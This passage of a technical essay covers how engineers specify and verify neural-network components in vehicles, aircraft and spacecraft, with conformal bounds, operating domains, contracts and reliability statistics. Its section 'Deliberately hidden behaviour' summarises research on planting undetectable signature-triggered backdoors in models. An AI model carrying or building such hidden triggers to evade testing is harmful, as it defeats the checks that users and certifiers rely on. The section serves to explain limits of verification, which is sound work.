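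The bounds are much looser in realistic scenes. For an airport with 878,217 blobs, the calculation took 20 minutes at 160 by 160 pixels. The colour range of a pixel had an average width of 0.64, on a scale where 1.73 allows any colour, whereas sampled images varied by only 0.07. Splitting the camera positions into smaller groups tightens the bounds, but slowly. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 groups to 200 reduced the width from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 minutes to 82. A verifier that uses these bounds has to cover many images that no camera position could produce, so it may fail to prove a property that is true.

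The theorem applies to the modelled scene. The method can accept a range of scenes as well as a range of camera positions, but an engineer has to describe the changes first. The proof does not cover rain on the lens, or a truck that parked there after the photographs were taken, unless the engineer anticipated and described it.

### When real images differ from the model

Two studies from November 2026 measured how much such differences can matter. Both used SPEED+, a public collection of about 60,000 computer-generated images of a satellite and 9,531 laboratory photographs of a mock-up. Some photographs were lit by diffuse light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and others by a lamp that imitates direct sun.

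In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) used a network that locates 11 points on the satellite. Conformal prediction turns each point into a small region, and the regions together give a set of possible poses (positions and orientations). They calibrated the method on generated images and tested it on the photographs, which breaks its assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. In the table, a silent failure is a set that looks valid but doesn't contain the true pose.

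| Specified coverage | Actual, diffuse light | Silent failures | Actual, direct light | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 26.0% |

At a specified coverage of 95%, actual coverage was 96.6% and 96.8%. An engineer who tested only that level would have found nothing wrong.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, used a deliberately simple network and got worse results. Regions calibrated to contain 90% of rotation errors contained 21% to 38% of them in diffuse light and 9% to 15% in direct light. Dolgov also tried to prepare the network for harsh light by adding random glare, blur and brightness changes to the training images, a reasonable guess at how the real images would differ. For the more adaptable version of the network, this reduced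 the average rotation error from 67 to 57 degrees in diffuse light. In direct light, the condition it was meant for, the change was no larger than the variation between training runs.

Chenni and colleagues had more success when they trained a second network to make generated images look like the laboratory photographs while preserving the satellite's shape, so the known poses remained valid. After calibration on these images, a 90% specification achieved 92.4% to 93.6% coverage, with silent failures in at most 3.0% of cases. However, the regions had to become much larger. In the two example photographs, the typical radius rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

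They can also state what the guarantee now requires. If d is the total variation distance between the error scores on converted and real images (the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event), the actual coverage is at least

1 − α − d.

The converted images therefore don't need to look real, as long as the network makes similar errors on them and on real photographs. This assumption is precise, but nobody can check it before the mission, because calculating d requires real photographs with known poses, which a space mission doesn't have. The experimental conditions were also favourable, because the test photographs had already been used, without their poses, to train the conversion.

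### Listing the permitted conditions

An operating domain states the assumption as a list of attributes with permitted values. Aviation and automotive regulators increasingly expect one. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, build one for the simplified collision-avoidance systems that Christensen's team later combined with stored corrections. Their method has four main steps:

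1. Describe how people will use the whole system, and list everything around it that could matter, from the airspace to other aircraft.
2. Give each attribute a range and mark it as included or excluded. For example, they include altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and exclude adverse weather.
3. Keep the attributes that affect the network, in the form in which it receives them. The vertical network needs the height difference between two aircraft instead of their altitudes. If each can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, that difference can reach 10,000 feet.
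4. Add the effects of sensors and people, such as positioning errors and the pilot's response time.

The result has 16 attributes for the vertical network and 18 for the horizontal one, though the text gives 16 for both. The MLEAP research consortium's earlier list for a similar system had only six numerical ranges. It didn't mention aircraft type, so the training data could have included helicopters.

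Even the longer list has unrealistic values. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's response time and the GPS error to zero. If two aircraft approach each other vertically at 10,000 feet per minute, a pilot who takes 5 seconds to respond loses about 830 feet of separation. Listing the zero response time is still useful, because a pilot who reads the list can object to it. The list also has a column for how often each value occurs, because statistical guarantees depend on the mix of conditions. They filled it in only for attributes with a single value and left 20 of the 34 rows blank until someone collects the data.

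The table format itself cannot express dependencies between conditions, because each row has a separate range and the domain includes every combination of the permitted values. The landing system that DaRePC analysed could work in dim light, but only when the sun was at a suitable angle. A table of separate ranges must either exclude some of those usable conditions or include dangerous ones.

Missing attributes are harder to deal with. Under the rules for these tables, an attribute that isn't listed is assumed to have no effect on the system, and engineers have to confirm this later. The satellite images show how easily this assumption can be wrong. Dolgov reports that the generated images and photographs covered the same range of distances and differed only in appearance. An operating domain that listed only distances and orientations would have included both kinds of laboratory light, and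 the 90% specification would have failed under each.

### Recognising a departure

Even a complete list of conditions doesn't help a vehicle that can't detect when it has left the domain. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide and said there had been no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

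Road works are foreseeable, and a rule that excludes closed roads takes one line to write, but to follow it the system must recognise a closure from cones, signs, police cars or an up-to-date map. The fault could have been in perception, planning, the map or the company's procedures, so the case isn't evidence against any particular component. It does show that a very experienced fleet can respond wrongly to a familiar condition in service.

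An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the data behind the specification. The satellite experiment contains a simple one. When no pose fits all the regions around the 11 points, the set of possible poses is empty, which serves as a warning. With calibration on generated images and 90% specified coverage, this warning caught 59% of the failures in diffuse light and 47% in direct light. With one of the two image-conversion methods that Chenni and colleagues tried, the figures were 55% and 59%. Failures without a warning became rarer mainly because there were fewer failures, and the warning still missed more than 40% of those that remained.

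Some departures cannot be detected from any single image. The earlier bound, for example, held for every bright image but only half of the dark ones, so it fails half the time on a night flight. Yet every image from that flight resembles something in the calibration data, so a detector that checks images one at a time is unlikely to raise an alarm. A detector could compare the recent share of dark images with the expected share, but it would need several images first, and the aircraft would be moving in the meantime.

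A designer could instead monitor the attributes in the operating domain directly. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, note that a vehicle can't accurately measure some of these attributes, such as the exact positions of other cars. They describe a method that learns a monitor from a formal description of the domain, using only variables that the vehicle can measure. Researchers have demonstrated it on driving, taxiing and landing systems. Designers would still have to bound the learned monitor's own errors.

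A detector therefore needs a contract too, which is unusually difficult to write. The detector should raise an alarm in time whenever the assumption fails, and only rarely otherwise. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary data. These matter because a detector that checks one image per second and wrongly rejects 1% of them, independently, will stop the vehicle about every 100 seconds. To measure missed alarms, engineers need examples of conditions outside the domain, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of, so a detector that recognises fog and snow in every test may still accept a closed road.

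### Deliberately hidden behaviour

The departures described so far were accidental, but a dishonest supplier can deliberately create much worse ones, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The supplier adds a signature check to an ordinary network. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the network gives whatever output the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. The supplier can make almost any input trigger the backdoor by changing it slightly.

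A customer who can only run the network would have to forge a digital signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor. If forgery is infeasible, as most of modern cryptography assumes, no efficient black-box test will find one. A specification based on tests would therefore describe the network's normal behaviour and miss the backdoor, and the trigger could be too small for a detector to pick up.

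The result concerns what a supplier could do, and doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such behaviour. A sound verifier with access to the weights wouldn't produce a false proof, but it would probably run out of time, because finding a counterexample would mean forging a signature. Conventional code that limits what the system can do, whatever the network's output, still works. But for a network from an untrusted source, an assumption such as "the inputs resemble the test data" can't rule out deliberately planted exceptions.

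### Measuring violations in service

Mitra and colleagues warn that guarantees based on recorded data are valid only while the system stays in a narrow operating domain. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real systems leave their domains undetected. If a guarantee holds whenever its assumption does, and a fallback keeps the system safe after every timely alarm, failures can happen only when the assumption fails without a timely alarm. For example, if a car met a closed road once every 1,000 hours and gave no timely alarm for one closure in 50, closures would cause at most one failure per 50,000 hours.

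None of the case studies here measured how often violations go undetected in service. Operators could measure this by recording how often each stated assumption failed and whether the system detected the failure. They would also have to check periods without an alarm, using extra sensors or human reviewers, because alarm records omit the violations that the system missed. Results from new cities, airports and seasons would be the most informative. If undetected violations stayed rare there, a written operating domain with a monitor would be a sound basis for a specification. If reviewers kept finding violations of conditions that nobody had listed, engineers would have to rely on limits that hold for any camera image.

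## Do component guarantees add up to a system guarantee?

Even if every component has a contract and every assumption holds, engineers still have to show that the contracts together imply the system requirement, and researchers disagree about how far this works. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2022) argues that contracts let engineers verify a system with learned components one module at a time and reuse the results in other designs. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) objects that most methods for bounding a network on its own don't address its interactions with the system it controls.

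### A worked feedback loop

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre line in metres. Without steering, the distance grows by 20% at each step. The controller subtracts half of the estimated distance y, and the estimate has an error v of at most b:

x′ = 1.2x − 0.5y, where y = x + v and |v| ≤ b.

Substituting for y gives

x′ = 1.2x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.7x − 0.5v.

If the vehicle is within r metres of the line, it is within 0.7r + 0.5b at the next step. Over many steps this bound approaches the value where r = 0.7r + 0.5b, which is 0.5b/0.3, or about 1.67b. No analysis could prove a smaller limit, because a constant error of −b holds the vehicle at exactly that distance.

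Now suppose the engineer has only an input-output envelope for the sensor. When x is between −r and r, the estimate y is between −(r + b) and r + b. This is true, but it treats x and y as if they could vary separately. The bound on the next distance becomes

1.2r + 0.5(r + b) = 1.7r + 0.5b,

which grows by at least 70% at every step. The table compares the two bounds for a vehicle that starts within 1 metre of the line, with b = 0.3.

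| Step | Bound with y = x + v | Bound with x and y independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.85 m | 1.85 m |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 3.30 m |
| 3 | 0.67 m | 5.75 m |
| 5 | 0.58 m | 17.03 m |
| Long run | 0.50 m | None |

In the worst case in the right-hand column, the vehicle is 1 metre to the right of the line but the estimate puts it 1.3 metres to the left, so the controller steers it further away. That would take an error of 2.3 metres, which the sensor never makes, but the envelope doesn't rule it out. Even a perfect sensor, with b = 0, would have a growth factor of 1.7.

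Running the same calculation backwards gives a requirement for the sensor. If the vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the line, then 0.7 + 0.5b ≤ 1, so b can be up to 0.6 metres. With x and y independent, the condition is 1.7 + 0.5b ≤ 1, which no sensor can meet, so an engineer who used the envelope would reject an adequate design.

A contract for perception in a loop therefore needs to relate the output to the input, for example by stating that the estimate is within 0.6 metres of the true position. Jafarpour and colleagues describe the same loss when the network is the controller. Some tools feed the full range of the network's commands into the vehicle's equations, which in effect treats the controller as an adversary and loses the stabilising effect of the steering. Jafarpour and colleagues instead bound the network's output with linear functions of the state, and they applied this method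 to a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

Splitting the range into small cells also recovers most of the relation. In the cell from 0.9 to 1 metre, with b = 0.3, the estimate is at least 0.6, so the next distance is at most 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 metres even if x and y are treated as independent. Twenty such cells cover the range from −1 to 1 and are enough to prove the 1-metre limit for errors up to 0.5 metres. As with Lipschitz bounds, this becomes infeasible with many variables.

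### When the controller changes

An engineer who measures b from recorded runs sees only the errors in the states those runs visited. Suppose the network's error is at most 0.2 metres when the vehicle is within half a metre of the line, and at most 0.9 metres elsewhere. With the controller above, a vehicle that starts close to the line stays within 1.67 × 0.2 = 0.33 metres of it, so no recorded error exceeds 0.2 metres.

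The engineer then makes the steering gentler, subtracting 0.3y instead of 0.5y. The loop becomes x′ = 0.9x − 0.3v, with a long-run bound of 0.3b/0.1 = 3b. With b = 0.2 this gives 0.6 metres, which would be safe if errors never exceeded 0.2 metres. But the vehicle can now drift more than half a metre from the line, where errors can reach 0.9 metres. Errors that large could carry it up to 2.7 metres away, even though the network hasn't changed and the old measurements were correct.

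A bound that holds at every position within the 1-metre limit would avoid this problem, which is one reason perception contracts require conformance in every safe state. Conformal bounds usually cover only the distribution of runs used for calibration. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) call this problem a circular dependence, because the error bound determines the controller, which in turn determines the errors.

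In their example, the faulty component is a model of the system's motion. The real system moves at a rate of −(1 + x)u, where u is the command, but the model predicts a rate of u. The system must keep x at or above zero. During calibration the command is always negative, so x always rises and every run is safe. These runs give a bound r on the model's error. A standard design method then uses r as a safety margin and requires u ≥ r at x = 0. According to the model, this command moves the system away from the limit, but in reality it pushes x below zero. The model's error at that point is 2u, which is at least 2r. No margin is large enough, because a larger margin requires a larger command, which increases the error.

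Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' solution is to change the controller gradually. After each change, they collect new runs and recalculate the bound, adding an allowance for how much the next change could increase the error. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a controller known to be safe and uses data from that controller to decide how far a new one may depart from it. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) calibrates small regions of the state space separately and assumes that, within each region, a new controller changes the probability of any set of errors by at most δ. If δ is 0.03, the engineer calibrates for 98% coverage to be sure of 95% under the new controller.

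These methods work if errors change gradually as the controller changes. But in the steering example, the error bound jumps from 0.2 to 0.9 metres at one position, so even a small controller change needs a large allowance if it lets the vehicle cross that position. An engineer might not know about the jump until a vehicle has crossed it. Some methods avoid this allowance by adjusting the bound during operation, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one such method guarantees only a long-run average miss rate. The misses could therefore all come in the first minutes after a change.

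### Failures that coincide

Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors that each fail on 1% of trips, and the car is in danger only when both fail. If the failures are independent, multiplying the probabilities shows that the car is in danger on 0.01% of trips, or one in 10,000. Without that assumption, the guaranteed upper bound is 1%, because both detectors might fail on the same trips.

Two networks trained on similar images are likely to share gaps in their training data, so their failures will probably coincide more often than chance. Suppose 2% of trips are foggy, and each network fails on 40% of foggy trips and 0.2% of clear ones. Each then fails on about 1% of all trips. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both fail on

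0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.32%

of trips, which is 32 times the simple product. If they fail on the same foggy trips, the figure is at least 0.8%.

When a system needs all of its parts to work, engineers can add the parts' failure probabilities to get an upper bound on the probability that the system fails, as they do for the time steps of a run. This bound holds however the failures are related. The table compares it with the result for independent failures.

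| System fails if | Each part fails | With independent failures | Safe bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts fails | 5% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Any of ten parts fails | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| Both of two parts fail | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |

The sum is only slightly conservative in the first row and somewhat more so with ten parts. For redundant parts, where engineers are most tempted to assume independence, doing so can understate the risk by a factor of 100.

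Nuzzo proposes stochastic contracts, which use probabilities for the parts of a design to derive probabilities for the whole, and lists perception with several sensors as an application. These contracts still require the probability that sensors fail together, which engineers can't determine by testing each sensor separately. For two sensors, they can estimate it by running both networks on the same scenes and counting how often they fail together, but this means measuring the pair as a single component.

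### Units, timing and meaning

Two contracts can also appear to match while referring to different quantities. The taxiing controller described earlier multiplies the estimated heading error, in degrees, by 0.44. If a new network output the error in radians, a heading error of 10 degrees would arrive as 0.17, and the steering correction would be 0.08 instead of 4.4.

Timing errors are harder to notice. A network may guarantee that its estimate is within 0.5 metres of the vehicle's position when the camera took the image. If the vehicle can move 0.2 metres sideways before the controller uses the estimate, the error by then can be 0.7 metres, more than the 0.6 metres the worked loop allows.

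A quantity can mean different things in two components even when its units and timing match. Suppose a network measures the distance to the car in front from a camera mounted 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, and the braking controller uses this number as the gap between the bumpers. Even if the network's measurement is exact, the controller overestimates the gap by 1.5 metres. Each team could prove that its component meets its contract without finding the mistake, because the fault is in neither component.

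### Contract algebra and Pacti

Engineers can partly automate combining contracts. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that calculates with contracts written as linear inequalities. For example, one component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees an output o ≤ i. A second component takes o as its input, assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees a final output o′ ≤ o. For the pair, Pacti returns the contract "if i ≤ 1, then o′ ≤ i". The limit on i drops from 2 to 1 because the second component needs o ≤ 1 and the first guarantees only o ≤ i.

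The textbook formulas would also give a correct answer, but it would contain the internal signal o, and the formulas would grow with every operation. Pacti removes internal signals and returns a slightly weaker contract that a person can read. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) uses Pacti while designers are still deciding how to divide a system into parts.

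The most useful operation for learned components is the quotient. Given a contract for the whole system and contracts for the parts that already exist, it gives the contract for the missing part. The 0.6-metre limit in the worked loop came from a calculation of this kind. Incer and colleagues applied the quotient to a car that must respond correctly to whatever is on a crosswalk. The system contract requires the car to handle a pedestrian at distance d correctly with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), for d from 1 to 10. If the perception network recognises pedestrians with probability p, the controller guarantees correct behaviour with probability at least 1.58p − 0.622, provided that p is at least 0.6. Pacti finds that the network must satisfy

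p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and p ≥ 0.6.

It must therefore recognise 95.7% of pedestrians at distance 1 and 70.5% at distance 5. For other objects, 30% is enough, so developers can focus on pedestrians.

The algebra is exact, but some of its inputs are estimates. Incer and colleagues obtained the controller's guarantee by calculating probabilities for a sample of error rates and fitting a straight line below them. They calculated those probabilities with a Markov chain like the one for TaxiNet, so persistent errors could make the real car less safe than the contract implies. The system contract is also weak. At distance 1 it requires correct behaviour only 89.1% of the time, and at distance 10 it requires nothing.

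Pacti also returns an error when two parts feed each other and each part's assumption depends on the other's output. Perception and control often form such a loop. In the worked example, the network might guarantee an error below 0.6 metres only while the vehicle is within 1 metre of the line, and the vehicle might stay within 1 metre only while the error is below 0.6 metres. If both conditions failed together, neither contract would be broken, so the contracts alone don't prove the system is safe.

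Induction over time steps fills this gap. The vehicle starts within 1 metre, so the first estimate is good enough to keep it there for the next step, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. An engineer can represent this in Pacti by giving the position at each step its own variable, which removes the loop. Mismatched units are harder to catch this way because a Pacti variable is a name with a set of possible values, so two contracts can share the name "distance" while one team means feet and the other means metres.

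### Vehicle and the embedding gap

The numbers inside a network usually have no units. Developers rescale the inputs, often to a range from 0 to 1, because networks learn better that way. A verifier proves a property of the rescaled numbers, but the proof about the vehicle needs a property in metres. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two properties.

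No single tool can do the whole proof. Proof assistants are good for proving properties of programs and physical models, but the largest network verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Network verifiers can handle far larger networks but can't prove properties of the rest of the system. Engineers therefore usually write the property separately for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, then judge informally whether the three versions agree.

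Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof into three statements:

1. Any controller with a certain property keeps the system safe.
2. Any network with a corresponding property on rescaled numbers, together with the conversions into and out of those numbers, forms such a controller.
3. The trained network has that property.

They demonstrate this on a car in a crosswind on a road 6 metres wide. At each step, a network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, s and s₋, and returns a change c in sideways velocity. The sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres, and the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step. The property of the controller is that

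|c + 2s − s₋| < 1.25

whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. If the steering and wind did not change, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last, from p₋ to p and then to 2p − p₋. Its true next position is therefore 2p − p₋ + c plus the change in wind. Using the readings instead of the true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, and the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car stays on the road. The same argument applies at every later step.

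The property relates the network's output to its inputs, as the contract in the first worked loop did. An envelope for the output c alone would have to run from at least −8.5 to 8.5, because c must exceed 8.5 when the previous reading is 3.25 and the current one is −3.25, and must be below −8.5 when the readings are swapped. The proof would fail if it relied only on an envelope that wide.

The network receives (s + 4)/8 instead of s, so a reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If z and z₋ are the rescaled readings, the condition to verify becomes

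2.75 < c + 16z − 8z₋ < 5.25.

Few engineers would recognise a safety requirement in this formula, or notice if one of its numbers were wrong. With Vehicle, they write the property once, in metres, and the tool translates it for the verifier Marabou. Vehicle converts any counterexample Marabou finds back into metres. If Marabou proves the property, Vehicle passes the result to the proof assistant Agda for use in the proof about the car. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof stops working if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. The same property can guide training, but training alone doesn't guarantee that the network satisfies it.

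Daggitt and colleagues proved that the translations for training and for the verifier are correct, but did not prove this for the Agda translation. The Agda proof also assumes that Vehicle correctly reports the verifier's success and that the network's arithmetic is exact. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* compares Vehicle with CAISAR, a platform that supports many more verifiers but has a less expressive specification language.

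Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario and acknowledge that Vehicle is not easy to apply to computer vision, because that field has no clear definition of a correct answer.

### Cheaper proofs for conventional code

Proofs about the conventional parts of a system now take much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 of these test programs, that no input under 64 megabytes causes a crash, a memory error or a failed check. The proof assistant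 Rocq checked every proof. The work took a few weeks, whereas verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years.

The seL4 proof establishes much more, however, because it shows that the kernel behaves exactly as specified. A program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong answer. The new proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time.

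Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right property and modelling the system accurately. They work for a company that sells verification, but their examples support the point. When researchers asked leading AI models to write formal models of real software, the results scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. In another case, an AI system had to formalise the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. It declared x to be a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable. A contract whose assumption can never hold has the same defect, since every component satisfies it.

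For conventional code, engineers can usually fix such mistakes, because they know what the code is for and can compare the model with the program. The taxiing controller's steering law is one line of arithmetic, and proving that its code computes that line correctly should now be practical. The aircraft also needs a bound on TaxiNet's error that holds for every image of a real taxiway, and easier software proofs don't provide that bound.

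## How rare a failure can be ruled out, and what certifiers accept

There is no proof for real taxiway images, so a bound on TaxiNet's error has to come from measurement, which can only rule out failures common enough to appear in the data. Most of the measured bounds described so far hold with a probability of about 95%, while the usual limit for the worst failures on a large passenger aircraft is one per billion flight hours. Researchers disagree about how much of that gap other kinds of evidence can close.

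### The rule of three

Suppose a component fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives such a run a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/T per hour. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/T.

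The table applies the rule to the usual limits for large passenger aircraft.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 10,000 years to fly 3 billion hours.

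Existing datasets are much smaller. Even if TaxiNet had made no dangerous error on any of Boeing's 11,108 images, the rule would exclude only rates above one in 3,700 images. At one image per second, that would allow almost one dangerous error per hour of taxiing. Conformal prediction has the same problem, since a finite bound with a miss rate of one in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration cases.

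The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 runs, and the light on each run makes all of its images easy or all of them hard, there are only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this problem for the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. In their method, the assessor states how much they doubt independence instead of assuming it.

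A clean record can also come from a faulty test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists this among the pessimistic explanations that an assessor has to exclude with other evidence. For a perception network, the oracle is often a set of human labels. If the labelers miss the same faint obstacles as the network, no number of tests with those labels will reveal the failures.

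### The case against relying on tests

Two papers set out the classic argument. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require far too much testing. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its numerical requirements, and that although some of it may well be good enough, they have no way to show it.

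A short calculation illustrates how weak a clean record is by itself. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among the possible failure rates. After T hours without a failure, each rate λ has a weight proportional to e^(−λT), and averaging over these weights gives the probability of surviving another t hours as

T / (T + t).

For t = T this is one half. A component that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, and about one chance in a million of surviving another billion.

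These arguments apply to conventional software as much as to neural networks. The question for learned components is whether engineers have evidence besides the tests.

### Adding prior evidence

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) accepts that testing alone can't demonstrate ultra-high reliability, but proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to give credit for evidence that predates the tests. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the earlier evidence supports. The method assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits those beliefs, which protects against unstated optimistic assumptions about the rest of the distribution.

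For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component has no dangerous faults at all. In the least favourable case, the other 10% of the probability lies just above the permitted rate b. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the component meets the limit is then at least

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−bT)).

This reaches 95% when bT is about 0.75. For a limit of one in 100,000 hours, the test would take 75,000 hours instead of 300,000, which is a useful reduction. For one in a billion, it would take 750 million hours, and even an assessor who was already 94% sure would need about 190 million. So at the strictest limits, the assessor must have nearly all the confidence before testing starts.

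Assessors rarely have grounds for such a belief about a perception network. An assessor might think it likely that a short, carefully reviewed program has no dangerous faults, but TaxiNet's developers already know that it makes large errors. They would have to argue that its dangerous errors are extremely rare, which is the claim they wanted the tests to support.

### Redundancy, monitors and partial proof

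Redundancy could reduce the testing needed to show that a dangerous failure is rare, if the redundant channels fail independently. Suppose an aircraft has two perception channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and it is in danger only when both fail in the same hour. With independent failures, this happens once in 10 billion hours, and engineers can test each channel separately in a feasible time.

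It is hard to show that the two channels' failures are independent enough. If the first channel fails once per 100,000 hours, meeting a limit of one failure per billion hours requires that no more than one in 10,000 of its failures coincide with a failure of the second. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 30,000 failures of the first channel without a coincidence. Collecting them would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli identified independence as the key assumption behind redundant software and considered it problematic. Networks trained on similar images give more reason to doubt it, as the earlier example of two detectors in fog showed.

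A run-time monitor is easier to test because engineers can inject errors instead of waiting for them. If a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss one in a million of these and still meet the limit. Three million injected errors without a miss would support that figure. A simulator could generate them, but they would have to resemble the errors the network makes. A monitor simple enough to prove correct avoids this requirement. Its remaining risk comes from sensors, brakes and other hardware, for which engineers often have long service records.

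A proof that covers part of the input space also reduces the testing needed. If a proof covers the conditions in 99% of flight hours, a failure rate of one in 10 million hours in the remaining conditions is enough to meet the overall limit. Engineers would still need 30 million hours of testing in those conditions, a hundredth of the original figure. In the hybrid collision-avoidance system, proofs and stored table entries together cover the whole demonstration, so engineers don't need to measure how often the network disagrees with the tables.

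Researchers broadly agree that tests alone can't show that a failure rate is below one in a billion. Other evidence can provide most of the support for collision-avoidance networks with a few numerical inputs, but nobody has yet supplied evidence that strong for networks that take camera images.

### Evidence from a whole fleet

Waymo's crash record is strong evidence that its driverless taxis are safe, and it doesn't depend on a specification for any component. According to the Fortune article mentioned earlier, Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to count directly, so the comparison doesn't need a model of the cars' perception errors or an assumption that failures are independent. It also reflects mismatched units, delays and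 interactions between components, which testing each component separately can miss.

At an average speed of 20 mph, a rough guess for city driving, the mileage amounts to 13.5 million hours. If a kind of failure had never happened in that time, the rule of three would exclude rates above about one in 4.5 million hours. That bound is far stricter than the limit for major failures on aircraft, but the total is still less than 1/200 of 3 billion hours. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so even this fleet has driven too little for a precise comparison of deaths.

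The result depends on the whole service, including the cars, the maps, the streets and the company's procedures, so an engineer can't move the perception network to another vehicle and expect the same crash rate. A good average also doesn't rule out a weakness in one situation, as the trouble at the freeway construction closure showed. The fleet record is better evidence than any component test for deciding whether the existing service is safer than human driving, but engineers still need component specifications to design the next system from the same parts.

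### Development assurance for ordinary software

Aviation authorities have long avoided the measurement problem for conventional software. They set the rates in the table for failures of aircraft functions, but they don't require suppliers to measure a program's failure rate. Instead, each function and piece of equipment has a development assurance level. The Air Current explains that level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic and level E where it has no effect on safety. Level C corresponds to major failures. Developers must follow more rigorous procedures at higher levels.

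Much of the resulting evidence consists of links from requirements to design, code and tests, which let a reviewer check which requirement a line of code serves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organisations drafting aviation's first standard for machine learning, explains why this approach fails for a trained model. People design conventional software for other people to understand, and its source code traces back to functional requirements. A network's detailed design comes from training, and nobody can directly trace its weights to requirements.

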